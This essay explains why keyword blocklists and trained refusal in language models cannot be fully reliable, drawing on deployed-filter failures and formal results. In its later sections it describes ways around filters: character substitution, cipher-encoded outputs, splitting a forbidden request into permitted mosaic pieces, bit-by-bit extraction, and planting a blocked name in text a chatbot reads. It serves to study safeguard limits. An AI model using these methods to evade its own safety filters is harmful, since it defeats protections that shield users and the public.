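# Why keyword and blocklist filtering cannot secure language models, and why learned refusal is probabilistic

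## How a language model refuses, and where filters sit

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools on these models, and nearly all of them want their products to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. The two common methods are to filter the text entering and leaving the model, and to train the model itself so that it is likely to refuse such requests.

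Some argue that neither keyword filtering nor learned refusal can ever be perfectly reliable. How harmful a text is depends on what it means and what people can do with it, and a list of forbidden words captures neither. Training changes the probabilities of a model's responses without setting them to zero. Whether the argument is right, and how much it matters, depends a good deal on how filters and models work.

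### From scores to words

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes how a model produces an answer. The model takes in all the text so far (the company's standing instructions, the user's prompt and any of the answer already written) and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

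The softmax formula is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its raw score, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more varied when it is high and less varied when it is low. The exponential function is positive for every input, so softmax gives every token some probability above zero, however poor its score.

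Suppose a company has trained its cooking assistant to decline questions about tax, and a user asks one. For simplicity, assume the answer can open only with "Sorry" (a refusal), which scores 9, or "Sure" (the start of a compliant answer), which scores 4. Only the gap of 5 between the scores matters, because the formula for the probability of "Sure" reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(5 / T)), where T is the temperature. At temperature 1, that is about 1 / (1 + 148), or 0.7%.

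| Temperature | Chance of "Sorry" | Chance of "Sure" | One "Sure" in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 22,000 answers |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 149 answers |
| 2 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 13 answers |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. In a similar example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent has four options, and the chance of the lowest-scoring one rises from 0.1% at temperature 0.5 to 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. High temperatures weaken refusal in practice because they flatten the probabilities in this way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the weakening on seven models.

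A decoder can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, or it can decode greedily, always taking the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, the cooking assistant outputs "Sorry" every time. Dividing by a temperature of 0 is undefined, so software that offers this setting generally treats it as a request for greedy or nearly greedy decoding. Top-p sampling falls between the two methods. The decoder keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to make up a chosen share of the probability, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. If that share is 95%, "Sure" is excluded at temperature 1, where "Sorry" alone exceeds 95%, but included at temperature 2. Excluding tokens changes the support, which is the set of outputs with a probability above zero.

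So a company can make its assistant refuse this particular prompt every time, or very nearly. (Hydari and Iqbal note that on shared servers the same prompt can yield slightly different probabilities between runs, even before any sampling.) But the decoder cannot stop the scores from changing when the prompt changes. If the user rewords the tax question and the gap shrinks from 5 to 1, the compliant opening has a 27% chance at temperature 1. If the gap turns negative, greedy decoding produces "Sure" as reliably as it produced "Sorry" before. The word "probabilistic" therefore covers both the randomness of sampling on a fixed prompt and how the odds of refusal vary across the enormous range of prompts that people might type.

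Refusals run over several tokens, and the first may not determine whether the model refuses. "I" can begin either "I cannot help with that" or "I would start with the onions". Still, the two-opening picture is more realistic than it looks. Howard and colleagues based their method on the observation that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing, because refusals begin in predictable ways.

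### Where the refusal comes from

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency by fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. In the simplest version, they train the model on requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals, to make those responses more probable. In another version, people or other AI models compare alternative answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training with either kind of rater as a way to teach a model not to respond to harmful queries, but adds that these techniques are not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

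Where the examples come from shapes what the model learns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released that July, describes biology examples that were synthetic, taken from real use, or a blend of the two. The company developed them from scenarios of how someone might misuse the model, and added data near the boundary where earlier models had refused too little or too much. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a related aim for conversations about self-harm, which is for the model to respond with care instead of declining to engage.

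Learned refusal is a tendency, acquired in training, to decline certain requests. It is stored in the model's weights along with everything else the model has learned. When the cooking assistant receives the tax question, each cycle computes scores, picks a token and appends it, as it would for a question about soup, without looking up "tax" in a table of prohibited subjects.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and says this helps them follow the company's policies. Such a model may well write out the relevant policy and apply it to the request. Writing out the policy can make a refusal much more likely, but it does not add a mechanism that enforces the policy, because the model generates both the chain of thought and the answer token by token.

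### One request through a product

The model is usually only one part of the system the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says that separate classifiers on input and output are now standard for the most capable models. The tax question would pass through something like the following.

An input filter receives the prompt before the model does. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier with openly published weights, is built for this position. It labels the prompt safe or unsafe and scores it for each category of harm. The application then acts on the result, and might block the prompt, ask the user to clarify, send the prompt to a larger model, log it, or pass it to a person for review. Anthropic has another option, which it calls response steering. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's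 system prompt before the model answers.

If the prompt gets through, the model generates an answer, and learned refusal may or may not stop it from complying with a harmful request. An output filter checks the answer, often while it is still appearing on the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this stage in detail. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity during generation. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. A two-step monitor also scans every conversation. A fast classifier flags those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model assesses them and blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

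Account monitoring can detect patterns that no single exchange reveals. Forty tax questions sent to the cooking assistant from one account in an afternoon, each worded a little differently, suggest that someone is trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI can put such an account under closer review, restrict it or ban it.

Each stage can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for Azure OpenAI, if the filtering system is down or too slow, a request still completes without filtering. Microsoft evidently prefers an unfiltered answer to no answer, as would many business customers.

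### Word lists and guard classifiers

The filters in such a product are of two kinds. The first uses a blocklist, which is a list of words, phrases or patterns, and blocks any text that matches an entry. It is a syntactic filter, meaning that it decides by the form of the text. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a current example from Amazon's cloud business. A customer can enter up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and the filter blocks exact matches in prompts and responses.

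A guard classifier is a separate trained model that scores prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It attempts to be a semantic filter, which judges text by what it means or enables. The same Amazon product includes one that assigns each text one of four levels of confidence that the content is harmful, and the customer chooses how much confidence is required to block it. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the lowest filter strength blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while at the highest strength low confidence is enough. A third feature blocks whole topics, and AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* warns customers not to use it to catch individual words, which the word filter is meant to do.

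If the cooking assistant's blocklist contains "tax", it lets through a question about how much of a salary the government will take but blocks a request for a cake for a tax-day party. The list makes both errors while working as designed. A good classifier would probably judge both requests correctly because it was trained on many ways of asking about tax. But it classifies requests by the same kind of process that produces the model's refusals, and its scores have some rate of error.

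A stricter design, the allow list, blocks everything except approved inputs or outputs. It suits a telephone menu but not open conversation, which has too many possible sequences for anyone to approve one by one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of just twenty tokens.

Companies still use blocklists alongside classifiers. Microsoft ships them by default with its classification models, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists them among the company's guardrails. It also mentions hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known files. Anthropic uses hash matching to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Matching against a list is sensible here because the target is a fixed set of items.

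### Counting the failures

A safeguard, whether a filter or the model's own refusals, can fail by letting harmful content through (missed harm) or by stopping a harmless request (false refusal). Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, at least for a given model or classifier, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless content along with more harmful content.

OpenAI's biology tests of two successive models, run without the surrounding filters, show the trade-off on a small scale. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of prompts about severe risks, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1%.

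OpenAI also published the recall of its GPT-5.6 monitor, meaning the share of harmful cases that it caught, on a deliberately difficult test set. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the answer, and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Using both checks caught more cases than using either alone, but fewer than if their errors were independent. If the two biology checks failed independently, and either one sufficed to catch a case, together they would miss about 1.3% of cases, but the monitor missed 5.2%. For cybersecurity, they would miss about 5%, compared with an actual 19.4%. The most likely explanation is that cases that are hard to recognise in the prompt are often hard to recognise in the answer too. To reduce such overlap elsewhere in its system, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers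 so that their errors will coincide less often.

These figures describe tests on a fixed set of cases, but someone who wants a harmful answer can try again and change the approach. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests answered within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts is essential because a small chance on each attempt adds up. The cooking assistant at temperature 1 has a 0.7% chance of saying "Sure" on each attempt, so a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one "Sure" about half the time. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives an automated attacker a budget of attempts and credits the model only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of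 them.

### Three claims to test

The argument against perfect reliability breaks into three claims, and they need different evidence.

A word list cannot capture harm, because people use the same words for harmless and harmful purposes and can express the same purpose in other words. Refuting this would require a list that blocks harmful requests, allows harmless ones, and keeps doing both once users know it exists.

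Another objection is that trained refusal is probabilistic. This follows almost directly from softmax, which gives every possible token a nonzero probability, and on its own it would be a weak objection. If the logit for the refusal opening were 20 higher than the logit for "Sure", the chance of "Sure" at temperature 1 would be about two in a billion, and no company would worry about that. A mathematical proof shows, under assumptions that need care, that this kind of training leaves harmful outputs possible. The practical question is whether their probability stays tiny across all the wordings people can find.

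A layered defence, which places several safeguards around one model, lowers the risk without removing it. It helps most when the safeguards fail on different cases. How much their failures differ has to be measured, and may vary from one product to the next.

Filters and refusals can be worth having even if they cannot be perfect, but people on both sides of the debate confuse "cannot be perfect" with "is not worth having". OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor refused 59%. Before any filter acted, the new model still failed on roughly one request in twelve, about a fifth of the earlier failure rate.

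Whether such an improvement is enough depends on what the attacker needs. In planning safeguards against biological weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, every refusal, block and ban makes the attack harder. The same safeguards help much less when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

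## What word lists have done in deployed products

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL kept people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its profanity filter matched the second to fifth letters of the town's name. Programmers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

AOL's filter matched substrings, which are runs of letters that can fall inside longer words. A filter that matched only whole words would have let Scunthorpe through, but such a filter can match a word correctly and still block a harmless message. In February 2003, a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was then debating. In 2006, a filter stopped a Manchester man's emails to his council about a planning application because he had used the word "erection" for a building.

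Getting past a keyword filter takes little skill. When Hotmail rejected Craig Cockburn's surname in 2004, it first told him to replace the "o" with a zero, which is a standard way around such filters.

Word filters have led some publishers to change innocent names. The Canadian magazine *The Beaver* became *Canada's History* in 2010, after 89 years, because filters kept blocking its emails. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium gave much the same reason for renaming one of the gods in its Cthulhu products.

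### The list inside GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code, came with a list of 1,170 words it was not supposed to respond to or produce. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, investigated the list in 2021. According to *Banned*, NYU's account of the research, the list included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were meant to spare the company embarrassment.

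GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are numbers that a fixed formula computes from text. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published code that reproduces the formula. It starts from a constant t and, for each character c of the word, replaces t with

(33 × t) XOR c

where XOR is an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, and the program keeps only the last 32 bits of the result. The word "copilot" comes out as e2ff5182 (in base 16). Add an "s" and the result is 42e981b1. Nobody can read a word off its hash, but anyone can guess a word, hash it and see whether the number is on the list. Dolan-Gavitt adapted a password-guessing program to do that.

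Hashing hid the list from casual readers but did not improve the matching. A misspelled slur hashes to a different number than the correct spelling, and "liberal" hashes to the same number in an insult as in a sentence about liberal arts colleges.

In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users reported that the assistant stopped making suggestions in code containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in the fashion industry, which routinely classifies customers by age and gender. Another suggested adding a prefix to the word to get legitimate code past the filter. These are users' reports, and something other than a filter may have caused a few of the stops.

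### Whose text the C4 list removed

The best-documented word list in AI filtered models' training data rather than their output. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a huge collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but discarding every page that contains the word also removes a lot of medical text.

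*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus before and after filtering with the word list. Filtering cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

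Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, health, law or politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since the list also contains slurs.

The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

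The audit also compared removal rates by dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets, and they may exaggerate the gap. The model classifies dialect by vocabulary, so if a listed word also counts as a sign of a dialect, pages containing it will tend to get that label. This probably doesn't explain all of a nearly sevenfold difference.

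Hateful and lewd pages that relied on innuendo stayed in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues also pointed out that a slur a group has reclaimed is less offensive when a member of that group uses it. They recommended against using blocklists to build training sets from the web. The 2022 paper on *BLOOM*, a large multilingual model, later cited their audit as a warning.

### Patches at Microsoft and OpenAI

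Companies often adopt word lists after a public failure. In November 2023, people used Microsoft's image generator to make offensive pictures with Disney's branding, and Microsoft responded by blocking certain terms, according to OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). The following March, a Microsoft engineer wrote to US officials that the tool made harmful images too easily, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Within days, the tool was rejecting the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). Stuff tried the prompts and confirmed the blocks in *Microsoft censors Copilot AI prompts* (2024).

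None of these phrases is a request for anything harmful. CNBC had found that the tool responded to abortion-related terms with images of demons and monsters, so the problem was in the tool's output. Blocking the phrases stopped those images, but it also stopped any poster that a campaigner on either side of the abortion debate might have wanted. HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* reported that the tool also warned users that repeated attempts could lead to suspension.

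IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* found that the tool also blocked the misspelling "pro choce", so Microsoft evidently expected people to try other spellings. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) noted that violent car crash scenes, which a list of political phrases does not address, remained a problem after the change.

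OpenAI's best-known word list came to light in late November 2024. When users asked ChatGPT about David Mayer, it began an answer, deleted the text and displayed an error message (The Wall Street Journal, *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'*, 2024). The names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. According to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*, typing any of the names it tested anywhere in a conversation triggered the error.

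Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the halts to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, which is good evidence that the filter was outside the model.

Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first entry. In 2023 he threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica thinks the name block may date from then. But blocking his name also stopped true statements about him and any statements about other people named Brian Hood. Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had linked to an invented harassment claim, complained in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's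 Name?* (2024) of being falsely named and then "effectively erased". ChatGPT had also falsely accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement, but his name was not blocked when Ars Technica tested it.

OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. A theatre professor of that name, who died in 2023, had for years had his travel plans thwarted and his payments frozen because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether its block was connected to his case.

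Outsiders can also exploit a hard-coded name. Ars Technica reported that anyone could halt another person's session by hiding a listed name in material that ChatGPT was going to read.

### Microslop and unalive

In March 2026 Microsoft blocked the word "Microslop", a mocking name for the company's AI efforts, on the Discord server it runs for fans of Copilot. The filter checked messages between people and did not involve the language model, but the matching problem is the same. Users soon got "Microsl0p" through, as PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server* reported. Hotmail had suggested the same substitution 22 years earlier.

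Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) reported that users posted more and more variants after the ban, and that Microsoft barred accounts from posting, hid the message history and then locked the server. By the time Windows Central published *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt*, the word was no longer on the list, and people were flooding the server with far worse.

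New words can evade a blocklist just as misspellings can. Young people now say "unalive" for "kill" or "die", which they picked up from video platforms that suppress the plainer words. When a forum user called trebligdivad remarked on how many entries in one of Apple's safety lists for its AI models concerned death, another user replied that "unalive" did not seem to be among them. Even if Apple added it, users could coin another word that the list doesn't include.

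### The price of a longer list

A blocklist blocks harmless text that contains a listed word and misses harmful text that contains none. The obvious remedy for the misses is to add entries. For example, the cooking assistant that should decline tax questions might receive these eight messages.

- Tax: "How much tax do I owe?", "When is my return due?", "Can I write off a new oven?", "How much of my pay does the government keep?"
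- Cooking: "What cake suits a tax-day party?", "When do I return the roast to the oven?", "Should I write off a split custard?", "How long should dough rest?"

| Blocklist | Tax questions missed | Cooking questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| tax | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| tax, return | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| tax, return, write off | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The messages are hand-picked, so the steepness of the trade-off between missed harm and false refusals is artificial. Its direction would be the same for any set of messages, because text that matches a list still matches after entries are added. A new entry can therefore only block more text, which may reduce missed harm and may also increase false refusals.

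The tradeoff between catching unwanted requests and blocking legitimate ones depends on the entry. "Pro choce" has hardly any other use, so adding it blocks almost no legitimate requests, but it catches only people who make that one typo, and there are far too many possible rewordings to list. "Return" would catch many more tax questions, but it would also block ordinary cooking questions, such as when to return a roast to the oven. List makers start with the most distinctive words, so later entries tend to be more ordinary.

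Looser matching also blocks harmless text. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, used a filter that also compared words by sound. In Māori, "wh" usually sounds like "f", so the filter blocked searches for the town's name. The town then added its name to a list of exceptions. That works well for a place name, but for the cooking assistant, an exception for "tax-day" would allow the request for a party cake and also let through "What do I owe by tax-day?"

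### Where the target is a string

Exact matching does well when the thing to block is itself a string of characters. If a company wants to keep one of its own passwords out of its chatbot's answers, it knows every character in advance, and the password has no innocent second meaning. An accidental leak will normally reproduce it exactly. (A deliberate one need not, so the list is a guard against accidents more than against thieves.)

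Identifiers with a fixed format, such as payment card numbers, are nearly as good a target. Zuplo's *AI Gateway DLP Inbound*, the documentation for a product that scans traffic to and from AI models, describes a sensible standard setting in which a distinctive pattern triggers the rule on its own, but an ambiguous one also needs a related word nearby. The documentation warns of false positives in the "aggressive" setting, which counts every match, and suggests only logging the results.

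Matching detects verbatim copying well for a similar reason, since a copy is by definition the same string. GitHub (2021) wanted to know how often Copilot repeated code from its training data. Its researcher searched 453,780 suggestions from an internal trial for sequences of words and symbols that appeared in the same order in the training code. This let him dismiss many suggestions at once and focus on the interesting cases.

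Word lists are also suited to enforcing a company's house style. Trebligdivad noticed that Apple's files included rules for capitalising the company's brand names correctly, a task that depends only on spelling.

Hashes identify known files, including the abuse images that Anthropic looks for, but an ordinary file hash changes whenever the file does. The security newsletter tl;dr sec described a malicious program that appeared in more than a dozen variants within a day. Most differed only in trivial formatting, so they ran identically but had different hashes. A list of hashes matches copies that someone has already catalogued, which is valuable when the same files keep circulating.

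Word lists are also useful as emergency patches. Adding a phrase to a list requires no retraining, and the filter will catch that phrase every time, whereas training cannot guarantee that a model will always refuse. Microsoft could block a known bad prompt within days while it worked on the image generator. But such patches can be crude. In February 2018, Google hurriedly changed its shopping search to hide weapons, and shoppers could no longer find glue guns or Burgundy wine, whose names both contain "gun".

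Another participant in the discussion of Apple's lists compared word filters to padlocks, which deter opportunists even though a determined thief can defeat them. That is a reasonable defence of a filter aimed at casual misuse, but stories about a list's failures don't show how much misuse it deters.

### Cases without rates

A case report can prove that a filter makes an error, and often how, but not how frequently, because nobody outside the company knows how many requests the filter handled. Published cases are also a skewed sample. A chatbot that fails on a professor's name is more likely to be reported than one that correctly blocks a slur, and people who get something harmful past a filter have good reason to keep quiet about it.

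Outsiders often cannot tell what kind of filter failed. In 2026 a developer testing Apple's unreleased software reported, in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, that the on-device model rejected the request "Tell me about Judd Trump". Trump is a professional snooker player. A list containing his surname would explain the block, but so would a guard classifier that had learned to flag political topics. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a respondent apologised for the "headaches" and promised fewer false positives, without giving a rate.

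The C4 audit is the exception, because Dodge and colleagues had the corpus both with and without the filter and could count what it removed. But they checked only a small sample by hand to judge whether the removed text was harmless.

The missing numbers matter because a newspaper story about one wrongly blocked user could describe a filter that is rarely wrong or one that is usually wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a new list entry appears in 30 of the harmful ones. If the entry also appears in one harmless request in a thousand, the filter will block about 1,000 harmless requests along with those 30, and 97% of its blocks will be mistakes. If it appears in one harmless request in a million, the filter will make about one mistake.

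## What can be proved about filters that read text

A better word list or a different kind of filter might work where deployed lists have failed. Case reports can't settle this, but a proof can cover every filter of a given kind, including those nobody has built yet. A proof holds only under its assumptions, though, and results in this subject depend heavily on them.

### Counting the wordings

If each word in a 20-word sentence has three interchangeable wordings, the sentence has 3^20 versions, or about 3.5 billion. Amazon's word filter accepts 10,000 entries, too few to list every version.

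A blocklist could catch all 3.5 billion versions with three entries, because every version uses one of three options for its first word. Those entries would also catch many harmless sentences that contain the same words. Longer entries are more selective, but each extra word triples the number of entries needed.

| Length of each entry | Entries that catch every version |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 3 |
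| 3 words | 27 |
| 10 words | 59,049 |
| 20 words | 3,486,784,401 |

A request that depends on one rare technical name is easier to block, because blocking the name stops few other requests. This advantage lasts only until people describe the thing instead of naming it. The count also assumes that users keep the original word order, but someone trying to get past a filter can rephrase the sentence, split it in two or switch languages.

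Software can normalise spelling before it checks the list. It converts capitals to small letters, replaces digits with the letters they resemble, and deletes spaces and punctuation, so that "T4X" and "t.a.x" both become "tax". This handles many misspellings, including the zero in "Microsl0p", but not synonyms like "levy" or paraphrases like "what the government keeps", which contain no misspelling to correct. Deleting spaces and punctuation also creates some new mistakes, because a filter that matches substrings then finds "tax" in "pasta, xanthan gum".

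This arithmetic does not apply to a guard classifier, which has no list of wordings to complete. Showing that such classifiers have limits requires a different argument.

### Programs and Rice's theorem

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that filtering by meaning has limits that better classifiers cannot remove. They treat any filter as a function f with a set P of permitted texts:

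f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise

where x′ is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer". For a syntactic filter, a program can easily check whether a text is in P. The difficulty lies with semantic filters.

Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models now often write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. If the cooking assistant can write code, its owner might want to block any program that would ever print the word "tax". For any program Q, one can build a longer program that runs Q with its printing switched off and then prints "tax". The longer program prints the word if and only if Q finishes, so a perfect filter could decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing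 proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

The theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory. Real chatbots have a maximum message length, so the number of possible messages is finite, and a large enough table could in principle classify them all. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result therefore "does not technically apply", but they argue that the difficulty persists in practice, citing the long struggle to detect computer viruses.

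Rice's theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. It still allows a very cautious filter that blocks every program it fails to prove safe, which would miss no harm but refuse an enormous amount of harmless code. The theorem also applies only to programs, and most harmful text is not a program. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, therefore goes too far when it concludes that deciding whether to block text by its meaning is an undecidable problem.

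### When only the reader has the code

Another theorem by Glukhov and colleagues, about reversible transformations of text such as ciphers, does hold for messages of limited length. It assumes, first, that the model can apply any transformation a user asks for. Second, a transformed text is as forbidden as the original if the person receiving it can reverse the transformation. Third, the filter evaluates the model's output without information about which transformations the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must permit every text or none.

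To prove this, suppose the filter forbids the cooking assistant from writing "Your return is due in April" but permits "Let the dough rest for an hour". Let g be the transformation that swaps these two sentences and leaves all other text alone. The model could have produced the dough sentence by applying g to the tax sentence, and the user may know how to reverse g. The filter therefore has to block the dough sentence, because it may encode the tax sentence. This contradicts the assumption that the dough sentence is permitted. The same argument applies to every permitted sentence, so a filter that forbids any text must forbid all text.

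The 2023 version illustrates the general idea with a cipher that shifts each letter by three places. In its diagram, the input decodes to "all animals are equal", from George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and the output decodes to part of the line about some being more equal than others.

The assumption that a user may know any decoding at all is very strong. In the dough example, the key to the code is the fact that the dough sentence stands for "Your return is due in April", so a user who has the key has already read the tax sentence and learns almost nothing from the model. For a code to convey new information, the user and the model must agree on it before the answer exists, and it must work for many possible answers.

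An ordinary cipher meets that condition, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that a realistic attacker would have to use something like one. But simple ciphers produce gibberish, which a crude syntactic filter can block. The user also has to explain the cipher to the model, and a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer can read the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such filters. They describe a partial workaround in which the user and the model agree on a secret key through a standard cryptographic exchange that is safe from eavesdroppers, though the exchange itself would look very odd in an ordinary conversation.

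One could also drop the rule that a coded text is as bad as its original. This removes the contradiction, but the filter then gives no assurance about what the user learns. The lasting part of the result seems to be that what a reader can get out of a text depends partly on what the reader already has, which a filter that inspects only the text cannot check.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

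A user may be able to get a forbidden answer without a code by splitting the question into permitted ones. The cooking assistant must decline tax questions, but it needs arithmetic to scale recipes. A user asks it for 38,000 minus 12,000 in one conversation and for a fifth of 26,000 in another. The second answer, 5,200, is the user's tax bill, though neither conversation mentioned tax.

Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They write the forbidden whole as w = S(e1, e2, ..., en), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. A filter can judge each piece, but the user may collect the pieces through separate conversations, separate accounts or even different companies' models. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. In one of his novels, several robots that are forbidden to harm people each perform an innocent-looking step in a poisoning.

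They also consider an extreme case, an output filter that permits only the replies "Yes, chef" and "No, chef". If the model follows instructions well enough, a user can have one reply stand for 1 and the other for 0, and extract a forbidden answer one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a 100-character answer would take 800 conversations. An output filter on its own can therefore give a guarantee only if it permits a single reply. However, the attack works only if the input filter lets the instructions through, and account monitoring is designed to detect patterns like 800 such unusual conversations.

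Assembling a mosaic also requires knowledge. The user with the tax bill already knew the allowance and the rate, and someone who asks for a text one letter at a time must already know the whole text. The pieces are more dangerous the more they add to what the user could already do, which suggests measuring that addition directly.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed such a measure. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange and q the confidence afterwards, the leak is

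q × log(q / p)

The logarithm depends on how many times the attacker's confidence has multiplied, and the factor q gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly sure. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores a hundred times higher.

They tested it with multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, choosing ones that a guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. An attacking language model questioned a larger one while the classifier checked the prompts and answers. When the attacker broke the questions into innocuous parts, the classifier raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack, although an attack typically took six exchanges. An automated jailbreak method drew an average of 0.13 to 2.07. Splitting the questions also leaked more information than the jailbreak method in all four comparisons,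 but in one of them the difference could easily be chance. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly takes far less ability than carrying out a biological or chemical attack.

The same paper proves that limiting the leak makes the model less useful to honest users. Its example defence withholds answers at random, and does so more often when the worst-case leak is larger. This caps what an attacker can learn, but it also withholds the same answers from honest users who ask the same questions.

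### Locking a message inside an innocent prompt

The weak point of the cipher argument was that coded text looks like code. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) remove this weakness in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* by hiding a request inside an ordinary-looking prompt, so that a fast filter provably cannot distinguish it from a prompt with no hidden request.

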